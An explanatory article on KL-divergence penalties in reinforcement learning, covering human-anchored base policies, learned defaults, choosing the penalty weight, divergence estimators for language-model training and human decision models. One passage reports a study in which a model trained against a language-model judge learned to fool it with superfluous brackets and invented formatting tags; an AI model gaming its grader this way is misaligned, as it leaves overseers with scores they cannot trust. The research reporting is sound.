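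The Gaussian process slows training. In one of the walking tasks, it raised the time for one round of training from 12 to 47 seconds with 15,000 recorded steps, but only to 16 seconds with 1,000. A single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as all 15 in that task. These experiments measured task performance, not human-likeness, and the walking demonstrations came from a trained agent rather than a person.

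The problem is milder for anchors over a short list of discrete actions, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the anchor's error. If a clone wrongly gives an action a probability of one in a million, a policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the clone. High variance is also risky, because an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty to behave oddly with little penalty.

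### Pretrained generative models

A pretrained model used as the base policy can cover far more situations than a set of demonstrations for one task. But a language model reflects everything in its training text, so common errors and clichés also count as typical. Developers change what counts as typical when they tune the model on chosen answers before freezing a copy of it as the base.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) applies the same approach to robots. It trains a generative model on recordings of robot actions, cut into short sequences of equal length called skills. One network compresses each skill into a code of a few numbers, and another turns the code back into actions. A third network, the skill prior, predicts which codes are likely in the current situation. If the robot is holding a kettle, for example, lifting is more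 likely than sweeping.

To learn a new task, the agent chooses skill codes instead of single actions, with a penalty for diverging from the skill prior. This penalty replaces the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. In a large maze with a reward only at the goal, this method was the only one tested that reached the goal. An agent with the same skills but no skill prior often chose skills that ended in collisions. It also rarely stacked blocks or moved kitchen objects in the other two tasks, and did no better than agents that learned from scratch. The agent therefore needed both the skills and a base policy that made some of them more likely than others.

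Only the kitchen base was a model of people, trained on 400 recordings of them controlling a robot arm. A planning program produced the 85,000 maze recordings, and a noisy script produced the 37,000 block-stacking ones. Pertsch and colleagues wanted faster learning, for which the source of the recordings hardly matters, but it would matter a great deal if the aim were human-like behaviour.

### Defaults learned alongside the agent

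A learned default needs no recordings. Training alternates between improving the agent's policy under the penalty and updating the default to predict the agent's actions, which in effect makes the default a clone of the agent.

If the default received all the agent's information, it could copy the agent exactly. The penalty would then fall to zero and have no lasting influence on what the agent does. Galashov and colleagues prevent this by hiding some information from the default, such as the current goal, an arrangement they call information asymmetry. The default can then learn only habits that are useful whatever the goal is.

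For a set of tasks w, each with its own policy π_w, the default that minimises the average penalty is

π₀(a | history) = Σ p(w | history) π_w(a | history)

The best default policy is the average of the task policies, weighted by how likely each task is given what has happened so far. Suppose a driving agent always checks for traffic at a junction, then turns left on 60% of trips and right on 40%, depending on a destination that the default isn't given as input. The best default also always checks for traffic, so that habit incurs no penalty. The divergence from the default is 0.51 nats when the agent turns left and 0.92 nats when it turns right, which averages 0.67 nats over all trips.

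That average equals the mutual information between the agent's turn and the destination, which is how much the turn reveals about the destination. Any other default would give a higher average penalty. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from using the hidden information unless doing so earns enough reward. This links the method to the information bottleneck, a general technique for limiting how much information passes from an input to an output.

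Hiding different information from the default policy produces different default behaviour. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020), a simulated four-legged robot had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. A default that received only the robot's joint positions and similar body readings learned to wander about. When it also received the box's position, it learned to push the box, and when it received the targets' positions instead, it learned to walk towards them. The agent learned fastest with the default that received the box's position. Without a default, most agents learned to walk to their target but never discovered the reward for moving the box.

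Another of their experiments shows how much a default can learn. A simulated ball visited targets in sequences, some more common than others. The researchers trained one default with a memory of earlier steps and one without, then ran each by itself on a new task, which was to visit four targets in an order that had been fairly common in training. Each correct target earned 10 points, and completing the sequence earned another 50.

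| Default policy | Average score on the new task | Divergence from the true frequencies of target sequences |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 82.0 | 0.19 |
| Without memory | 33.9 | 0.76 |

The default policy without memory did worse than the one with memory, even though it received a signal showing how far through the sequence it was. It had learned to visit targets but not which orders were common. Agents that used the default with memory as their base also learned the new task faster.

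A default whose distribution has only one peak can also make a bad action the most typical one. In an example from Tirumala and colleagues, an agent should go left (−1) or right (+1) depending on a light that is hidden from the default. A single-Gaussian default has to cover both actions and may put its peak at 0, which is never a good action. In a box-pushing task, the agent's average divergence from a single-Gaussian default was 11.35 nats, compared with 2.64 for a default that could represent several peaks. Policies cloned from people can have the same flaw. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a clone with one peak may make driving straight into it the most typical action.

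Galashov and colleagues found that learned defaults brought limited or no gains when rewards were frequent or the robot's body was simple. Where a learned default helped, it worked better than penalising divergence from an older copy of the agent. This suggests the benefit came from hiding information from the default policy and not just from slowing down changes to the agent's policy. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence made no significant difference.

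A learned default can make an agent's behaviour more consistent across tasks, but it does not make the agent human-like. If the agent finds a strange way of walking that works for every goal, the default learns it, and the penalty then discourages the agent from walking differently.

### Building human movements into the action set

A designer can also restrict the agent's action set to human-like movements. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with Macro Action Quantization (MAQ) in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*. A macro-action is a short sequence of actions that the agent carries out as one unit.

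A network first compresses segments of human demonstrations into a small set of codes, called a codebook. A decoder then uses a code and the current situation to produce a sequence of actions similar to what a person did in similar situations. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose codes that maximise reward. There is no β to set, because the agent cannot trade human-likeness for reward. In KL terms, the codebook acts like a base policy that gives zero probability to every movement outside it.

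Luqman and colleagues extended this to a two-level codebook, which they call HiMAQ. It matches each segment to one of many fine codes, then matches that code to one of fewer coarse codes.

Both groups tested their methods on four tasks for a simulated hand: opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball. Each task came with 25 human demonstrations, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for comparison. They added the codebooks to SAC and to two algorithms that also learn from recorded data, RLPD and IQL. One of their similarity measures compares the sequence of situations in an agent's attempts with the sequence in human attempts, allowing for differences in speed. A score of 1 means the agent resembles people as closely as people resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it does no better than a random agent.

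| Algorithm | Similarity: alone / MAQ / HiMAQ | Success rate: alone / MAQ / HiMAQ |
|---|---|---|
| RLPD | 0.10 / 0.56 / 0.62 | 68% / 52% / 61% |
| SAC | −0.49 / 0.56 / 0.63 | 19% / 28% / 32% |
| IQL | 0.21 / 0.64 / 0.67 | 14% / 39% / 68% |

Plain behavioural cloning scored only 0.16 for similarity and succeeded 11% of the time. A clone trained on so few demonstrations may therefore not behave much like the people it copies.

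Without MAQ's codebook, RLPD opened the door in 96% of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand and pulled without gripping. With MAQ, it held and turned the handle as a person would. Restricting RLPD to the codebook can also lower its success rate. It drove in the nail in every attempt without MAQ, but in only 56% of attempts with it.

Guo and colleagues then showed 19 evaluators pairs of clips, one of a person and one of an agent, and asked which showed the person. An evaluator who could not tell the difference would choose the agent half the time. The 19 evaluators chose RLPD in 24% of pairs and RLPD with MAQ in 39%. In the 2026 study, 22 evaluators chose RLPD in 25% of pairs, RLPD with MAQ in 37% and RLPD with HiMAQ in 43%.

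In a second test, judges chose which of two clips looked more human, and here the two studies' results seem to conflict. In 2025, RLPD with MAQ won 71% of its comparisons, close to the 74% for real people. In 2026 it won 48%, RLPD with HiMAQ won 54%, and people won 71%. A win rate depends on the opponents, and the 2025 comparison included much weaker agents, such as plain SAC, which won 14%. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence that the agent had matched people. Luqman and colleagues also chose each agent's clips from the best five of its 25 attempts, ranked by success and human-likeness, so their tests did not measure the agents' usual behaviour.

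How a designer describes the actions still matters with a codebook. In HiMAQ, the policy chooses a fine code, but the decoder receives only the matching coarse code, so the fine codes add no new movements. Even so, RLPD succeeded 61% of the time when it chose among fine codes and 51% when it chose among coarse codes. The difference is not large compared with the variation between training runs, about seven percentage points.

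Neither study included an agent with an explicit KL penalty towards a human anchor, so it is unclear whether restricting the action set produces more human-like movement than a penalty would at the same success rate.

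## How the trade-off with reward is set

After choosing a base policy, the designer must decide how far the agent may depart from it, usually by setting the penalty weight β. Some methods instead limit the divergence directly, and some recent language-model training drops the penalty or changes the base policy during training.

### The frontier between reward and divergence

In the junction example, the rewards are 0 for waiting, 0.5 for edging forward and 1 for cutting in. Lowering β moves the tilted policy from copying people towards always cutting in.

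| β | Wait / edge / cut in | Expected reward | Divergence from people (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (copies people) | 70% / 25% / 5% | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 56% / 33% / 11% | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 40% / 39% / 21% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 13% / 35% / 52% | 0.69 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% / 3% / 97% | 0.98 | 2.79 |
| Near zero (reward only) | 0% / 0% / 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Each tilted policy maximises the combined objective, so no other policy with the same divergence earns more. The tilted policies therefore lie on a frontier, and most policies fall below it. For example, a policy that always waits has a divergence of 0.36 nats and earns nothing, while the best policy with that divergence earns 0.45.

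The slope of the frontier at each point is β, so a small further move away from the human base policy raises the expected reward by β times the added divergence. The returns diminish with distance from the base. The first 0.05 nats add 0.10 to the reward, and the last 0.20 nats add only 0.02. The frontier does not show how varied the policies are. Their entropy first rises and then falls as β shrinks.

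We can also choose β by deciding when the agent should start to prefer a rewarding but unusual action. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two actions are equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. People wait 14 times as often as they cut in, so with a reward difference of 1, the two manoeuvres are equally likely when β is 1/log 14, or about 0.38. The agent cuts in more often than it waits only when β is below that value.

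### The same β can mean different things

A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. The objective in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) multiplies the reward by a scale a and the divergence by a coefficient λ, so the effective weight is λ/a. If a designer keeps λ at 1 but scores the junction's rewards out of 10 instead of 1, the effective weight falls to 0.1, and the agent cuts in on 97% of approaches instead of 11%.

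Some algorithms rescale the reward automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, samples a group of answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a form of GRPO that also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the standard deviation is 0.50 when half the answers are right and 0.24 when one in sixteen is. The effective β is the stated β times the standard deviation, so the penalty is about half as strong on the harder question. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, subtracts the average but does not divide, so the effective β does not vary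 with the standard deviation.

### Fixed penalties, adaptive weights and hard limits

A fixed β keeps the relative weight of reward and divergence constant throughout training. The designer does not know in advance how far the agent will diverge, because that depends on how much reward it can gain by diverging.

The penalty weight β can be adapted during training. One simple rule raises β when the measured divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. *EXPO* (2026), a method for language models, instead ties the weight to accuracy. The penalty is weak when the model gets most of a batch of questions wrong and strengthens as accuracy improves, because a failing model has more to gain from moving away from the base model than one that already succeeds. That may suit mathematics, but it would be an odd rule for keeping a policy close to human behaviour, since it permits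 the largest departures on the hardest tasks. Some agents for Diplomacy and Hanabi train with a distribution over penalty weights, so that one agent learns a range of trade-offs.

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, replace the penalty with a hard limit. They point out that reward and divergence are on an arbitrary relative scale, which makes the weight hard to choose. Their algorithm, MPO, maximises expected reward on condition that the average divergence stays below a number ε. The solution is still a tilted policy, but the algorithm calculates the weight, which they call η. For a single decision, η is the value that minimises

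g(η) = ηε + η log Σ π₀(a) exp( r(a)/η )

The slope of g is the limit ε minus the tilted policy's divergence, so g reaches its minimum where the two are equal. At the junction, a limit of 1.11 nats gives η = 0.25 and the same policy as in the table. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, η rises to 2.5 and the policy stays the same.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues used MPO to train a range of simulated robots, including a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom, with the same optimisation settings apart from the number of samples between updates. This fits the idea that a limit is easier to set than a weight, but MPO differs from other algorithms in several ways, so the limit may not be the main reason. The base in MPO is the agent's own policy from the previous round rather than a human anchor, so the limit controls how much the agent changes in one round, not how far it ends up from where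 it started.

A limit ignores the scale of the rewards, which is a disadvantage when that scale matters. If cutting in saves almost no time, for example, all the junction's rewards might be a hundredth of their usual size. With a penalty at β = 0.25, the agent then barely departs from human habits, cutting in 5.2% of the time instead of 5%. With a limit of 1.11 nats, it still uses the whole allowance and cuts in 52% of the time, for a gain of about 0.005. A limit therefore suits a designer who knows how much departure is acceptable, while a penalty is better for one who knows how much reward would justify a departure.

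### Limits per step and limits per trip

The divergence over a trajectory is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the trajectories the agent produces. A designer can therefore limit the divergence at each step or the total, and the two constraints are not equivalent even when the per-step limits add up to the limit on the total.

Suppose a trip has ten junctions and cutting in earns a reward at only one of them. With a limit of 0.25 nats at each junction, the agent can cut in at most 21% of the time at the rewarded junction, and the allowance at the other nine goes unused. With a limit of 2.5 nats for the whole trip, it can behave exactly like people at those nine and cut in 90% of the time at the rewarded one. A limit on the total applies the same weight β to every step, whereas separate limits imply a different β at each.

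MPO limits the average departure over the situations in its stored experience, so it too allows a large departure in one situation if those elsewhere are small. Which kind of limit is better depends on the purpose. If other drivers need to predict the car at every junction, a limit on the total is a weak guarantee, because even a limit of 10 nats would let the car always cut in at three junctions.

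### The two directions of the divergence

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), averages over the agent's own actions, and the reversed penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues use for driving, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the base's. The reversed penalty has a different best policy, which GX-Chen and colleagues derive. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives r(a) + β π₀(a)/π(a) = Λ for every action that the base allows, so

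π(a) = β π₀(a) / ( Λ − r(a) )

Here Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Λ has no general formula, but a computer can find it by trial. At the junction, with β = 0.25, Λ is about 1.018.

| β | Usual penalty (wait / edge / cut in) | Reversed penalty (wait / edge / cut in) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% / 33% / 11% | 53% / 31% / 16% |
| 0.25 | 13% / 35% / 52% | 17% / 12% / 71% |
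| 0.1 | 0.1% / 3% / 97% | 7% / 5% / 88% |

The two columns measure divergence differently, so equal values of β do not mean equally strong penalties. Even so, the columns clearly differ in how the probability of a poorly rewarded action falls as β shrinks. Under the usual penalty, it falls exponentially. Under the reversed penalty, it falls roughly in proportion to β, so an agent with β = 0.1 still waits 7% of the time.

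The two directions of the KL penalty also differ on actions to which the base policy gives zero probability. The usual penalty rules these actions out, but the reversed penalty does not count them, because it averages only over actions the base takes. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy under the reversed penalty still avoids such an action if an action the base allows earns at least as much reward. But if the forbidden action earns more than every action the base allows, it can receive a large share of the probability.

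Suppose the driver could earn a reward of 1.2 by mounting the pavement, which no recorded driver did. With β = 0.25 and the reversed penalty, the agent mounts the pavement on 70% of approaches. At a reward of 1.01 it would never do so, because 1.01 is below the Λ of 1.018 that the other three manoeuvres already require. A designer who uses the reversed penalty therefore needs another way to exclude unacceptable actions, such as a negative reward.

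The usual penalty has the opposite weakness when the base probability is tiny but not zero. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE-RFT* that it discourages language models from useful lines of reasoning that the base rarely produces, because the penalty has no upper bound as the base's probability approaches zero. They compare the policy with a blend of itself and the base, απ + (1 − α)π₀, rather than with the base alone. The ratio of the policy to this blend cannot exceed 1/α, so with α at 0.5 no action can add more than 0.69 nats to the penalty per use, however rare it is under the base. This limit is an advantage for reasoning, but with a human anchor it would also cap the penalty on behaviour that people almost never show.

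### Estimating the divergence from samples

With three manoeuvres we can calculate the divergence exactly. A language model can produce far too many texts for that, so training programs estimate the divergence from the texts that the model happens to write. Let ρ be the base's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Three estimators are common:

- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = (log ρ)²/2
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

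The average of k1 over the policy's own samples is the divergence by definition. k3 has the same average, because ρ averages to one when the policy covers everything the base does. But k3 is never negative and usually varies less. For example, the junction policy for β = 0.25 has a true divergence of 1.11 nats. If the one sampled manoeuvre is a wait, k1 is −1.66, which is impossible for a divergence, and k3 is 2.61. Over many samples, the standard deviation is 1.42 for k1 and 0.86 for k3.

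A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good gradient. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that the learning algorithm makes heavily penalised tokens less likely. It can instead add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly, but the resulting gradient omits the effect of changing the policy on which samples it produces.

*A Comedy of Estimators* derived the gradients that the KL estimators k1 and k3 produce when added to the reward or to the loss. It then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, using KL coefficients β from 0.05 to 1.

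| Estimator and position | What the gradient does on average | Result when each model practised on its own current answers |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reduces the intended divergence | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing, but adds noise | Unstable at some weights |
| k3 in the reward | Follows a biased direction | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
| k3 in the loss | Reduces the reversed divergence at each token | Stable |

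GRPO made the last configuration popular, so many developers who meant to use the usual penalty have applied something closer to the reversed one. Training with this configuration is steady despite its biased gradient, so bias alone does not make training unstable.

Putting k1 in the reward nevertheless gave better models than putting k3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). Two models are too few to predict where the advantage will be largest.

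The study did not test k2, whose value is biased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that k2's gradient is correct when the samples come from the current policy, and combines this gradient with the value of k3. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that, of the three, only k2 was stable for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With k1, the estimated divergence fell far below zero while the policy drifted without restraint.

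*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps k3 but corrects for the fact that samples in a large training run often come from a slightly older copy of the model. It multiplies each estimate by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older copy. This makes the gradient unbiased and removes a source of instability. The gradient of plain k3 is proportional to ρ, which has no upper bound when a token is likely under the base but has almost no probability under the policy. In the junction policy for β = 0.1, for instance, ρ for waiting is about 1,100, so one sampled wait would outweigh the rest of a batch.

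### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* omits the KL penalty because its developers, like Mistral, expected a reasoning model to move far from its starting point. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% with plain GRPO. But the published breakdown attributes the gain to five other changes and does not separately test removing the penalty.

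Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by training two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. Either a fixed rule or another language model checked the answers.

| Model size and checker | Accuracy before training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
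| 0.5 billion, fixed rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion, fixed rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion, language model | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion, language model | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The KL penalty did not help accuracy when a fixed rule scored the answers. When a language model was the judge, the larger model trained without the penalty learned almost nothing except how to fool it. In runs of this kind, models filled their answers with superfluous brackets and made-up formatting tags, which the judge scored highly. Penalising the size of the training gradient instead, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, outperformed training with or without the KL penalty in all four settings.

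Without the penalty, a model can also gain accuracy on the trained task while losing knowledge that the reward does not measure. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 61% on mathematics and 35% on TruthfulQA without the penalty, and 51% and 48% with it. The penalty also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.21 to 0.125.

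These results make a general rule unlikely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, suggests that removing the penalty suits models that have not been fine-tuned, but that keeping it helps models that can already write coherent reasoning. The results of Ackermann and colleagues do not fully fit this. Their models had already been tuned to follow instructions, yet did at least as well without the penalty when a fixed rule checked the answers.

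### Resetting the base

NVIDIA kept a very small penalty, with β at 0.0001, and replaced the base from time to time with a recent copy of the model. With a fixed base, the penalty came to dominate the objective as training continued, and progress slowed. The researchers reset the base when test scores fell or stalled. In one case, scores on programming problems had dropped sharply and recovered after the reset. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's running averages, which could explain part of the recovery. The final 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on programming, but those gains came from the whole training recipe.

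Resetting the base lets the policy move further from the original base. If training reaches the tilted policy each time, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β). Ackermann and colleagues show that the result after i rounds is the tilted policy for the original base with a weight of β/i. Ten rounds at the junction with β = 1 end at the policy for β = 0.1, and the share of times the agent cuts in rises from 11% to 97%. With a human anchor, this would defeat the purpose of the penalty, because each new round would penalise departures from the previous round's policy instead of from human behaviour.

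Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β worked less well in practice than resetting, although in theory it could replace the resets. For a one-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, no fixed β matched the results of resetting. They attribute the difference to the path training takes, with long rounds settling in regions where small changes to the model barely alter the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. The benefit of resetting, measured by win rate against reference answers, varied widely across models and tasks.

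| Task and model | Fixed base | Base with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

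Other projects use a moving base mainly to keep training steady. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards short reasoning and refreshes the base at regular intervals so that the model does not suddenly learn to stop thinking. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the base late in training, as the model shifts to reasoning almost entirely in a new language. Performance fell substantially when the reset and the penalty were both removed, but the experiment did not test them separately. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the base is the copy of the model that wrote the current batch of answers. Without the penalty for moving away from this base, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Such a recent base slows changes in the policy without steering it toward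 any particular behaviour.

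## Whether people's own choices fit the same formula

An agent with a human anchor resembles people partly because its designer copied the base from them. It might also resemble them because people choose by roughly the same rule, taking worse actions exponentially less often than better ones. If that were the whole explanation, a designer could produce human-like behaviour with a suitable reward and β, without recordings of people. Experiments support the general pattern, but they also find that people favour their own habits, which a uniform base leaves out, and that their choices depend on more than a single weight can express.

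### Mistakes in games

Psychologists first studied random choice by asking people which of two lights or sounds was stronger. Answers varied most when the difference was small. Economists apply the same idea to payoffs with the logit rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(payoff/β). This is the tilted policy with a uniform base. Economists usually describe it by its precision, 1/β.

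In a game, the payoff of each option also depends on the other players, who make mistakes too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium that allows for this. Every player follows a rule of this kind and has correct beliefs about how often the others take each action. Under the logit rule, as β approaches zero, the mistakes disappear and play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

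Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each earn 8 if both cooperate and 3.5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting always pays more, so nobody cooperates in the Nash equilibrium. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 8p and defecting earns 3.5 + 6.5p. The quantal response equilibrium is the value of p that satisfies

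p = 1 / ( 1 + exp( (3.5 − 1.5p)/β ) )

With β at 2.5, p is 0.22. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) apply this β to several experiments, including a "battle of the sexes" game in which two players earn something only if they choose different options. One option pays 6 and the other pays 2.

| Game and choice | Nash equilibrium | Quantal response, β = 2.5 | People |
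|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating | 0% | 22% | 20–25% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with other payoffs, cooperating | 0% | 16% | 10–20% |
| Battle of the sexes, choosing the option that pays 2 | 25% | 39% | 37% |

The predictions are much closer to people's behaviour than the Nash equilibrium is. But Goeree and colleagues warn that a precision value that works in one experiment may not work in another with different subjects and payments.

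The theory can also be too flexible. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that its general form can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type. Goeree and colleagues reply that this flexibility requires errors that differ systematically between actions or depend on each other. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action, as in the logit rule, the theory predicts that players cooperate at most 50% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and choose the lower-paying option between 25% and 50% of the time in the battle of the sexes. These ranges are wide, so a good fit to one game is weak evidence, and fitting several games with one β is a stronger test.

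### Taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested an exponential rule on choices outside the laboratory, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving over 12 weeks. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, circular or noisy. They fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

The model describes a route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on interstates and the number of sharp left turns. The route's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The model learns the weights by adjusting them until the routes it predicts have the same average features as the drivers' routes.

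| Model | Share of distance matching the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% of distance matching | Average log-probability of drivers' routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Learned reward, no random choice | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Exponential rule at each intersection | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Exponential rule over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The two matching scores compare the driver's route with only the model's most probable route, so, like top-1 accuracy, they don't test the rest of the distribution. The log-probability tests the whole distribution. On average, the whole-route model gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that the intersection model did. Both models use an exponential, so this comparison doesn't show that an exponential is better than some other rule.

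A maximum-entropy model can fit drivers' routes well even if the drivers did not choose at random. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that every driver takes the best route but that an observer cannot see everything that makes it the best, and it proves that the maximum-entropy route model is a special case of this approach. For example, a detour to avoid roadworks would look random to anyone who had only the GPS records. An agent trained to reproduce how often drivers take each route would take the detour about as often as they do, but not necessarily when there were roadworks.

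### Duplicated options

The logit rule has a uniform base, so listing an option twice raises its weight, as it did at the junction. If the prisoner's dilemma gave each player two buttons that both meant "defect", the predicted rate of cooperation at the same β would fall from 22% to 12%, although the game would be the same. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Painting half of a city's buses a new colour should not draw commuters out of their cars, but the logit rule predicts that it would.

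The problem is harder to recognise with routes. Ziebart and colleagues treat equally good routes as equally likely, as in the earlier fork example, so three such routes would each get a third. But if two of the three share their first road, a model that applies the exponential at each intersection gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect, partly because the same model would give different probabilities for the return journey.

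That is reasonable if the three routes are different. But if the two that split only pass on opposite sides of a small square, most drivers would probably think of them as one route, and the 50/25/25 division is more plausible. With ten such variants instead of two, the whole-route model would send 91% of drivers down the shared road. The formula cannot determine which routes people regard as different, so that information has to come from the base.

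### Habits and mental effort

A non-uniform base also makes psychological sense if departing from habit takes effort. In Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's theory of information-theoretic bounded rationality, a decision-maker starts with a default distribution over actions and uses mental effort to change it. The effort is proportional to the KL divergence from the default, so the best choice is the tilted policy. Here β is the weight on effort relative to reward, and a person with less time or attention should stay closer to the default.

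The theory needs some account of where the default comes from. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, use the person's own average behaviour. In the notation used here, the probability of action a in situation s is

π(a|s) = P(a) exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

where P(a) is how often the person takes the action across all situations. P depends on π and π depends on P, so a computer finds them by updating each in turn. The average divergence of π from P is the mutual information between situations and actions, which Lai and Gershman call policy complexity. It is zero for someone who behaves the same way everywhere. Their theory, policy compression, holds that people maximise reward within a limit on this complexity. The mathematics closely resembles that of the learned defaults for artificial agents, with the current situation in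 place of the hidden goal.

Policy compression also solves the problem of exact duplicates. If two buttons always do the same thing, a person's choice between them need not depend on the situation, so the second button adds no complexity. The best policy gives the pair the same total probability it gave the single button.

To test the theory, Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people online to learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. A correct press earned a point, and participants normally had two seconds to respond. In one condition, each picture had a different correct key. In another, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key of their own. For those two pictures, both correct keys earned the same reward, so a logit rule with a uniform base predicts that people would use them equally often. Instead, people preferred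 the shared key, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations for one picture and 0.34 for the other.

This is good evidence that people favour common actions, but participants did so less than is optimal under the theory. They could have earned every point by always pressing the shared key, without looking at the pictures, yet they still varied their responses. Most earned less than the maximum reward possible for the complexity of their behaviour.

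Another part of the experiment cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity fell by half a standard deviation, and people made more errors. When they saw the picture with its own correct key, they more often pressed the key that was correct for the other two. Errors on the other two pictures did not shift in this way. The pattern fits a greater reliance on habit better than a general increase in randomness, which would have spread the errors more evenly.

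A follow-up experiment suggests that people also simplify by ignoring some of their options. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, analysed 75 people who chose among seven keys in response to six pictures. Six of the keys each earned 1 point for one picture and lost 0.18 for the others, while a seventh, safe key always earned 0.2. With shorter time limits, people used fewer different keys and pressed the safe key more. Thirteen participants used most of the keys but earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe one. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people had learned the rewards poorly, which is a different problem from a limit on complexity.

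### Planning around a default

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose that a brain might also use a default policy to make planning easier. In a maze, the best first turn depends on the best second turn, and so on to the end. Their model avoids this difficulty with Todorov's linear planning equation. The brain would store a map of how close each place is to every other place for someone following the default. To find the value of a starting point, it would add up the exponentials of the rewards at the possible goals, weighted by the map, and take the logarithm.

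The map does not depend on the goals, so the brain could keep it when the rewards change. In a classic experiment, rats explored a maze with food in two boxes and later received a shock in one of them. On their next run, they avoided the path to that box, although they had not taken it since the shock. The model does the same in simulations. It also solves a multi-stage choice problem that many people can solve. An earlier theory, in which the stored map reflects the agent's past choices, fails on this problem.

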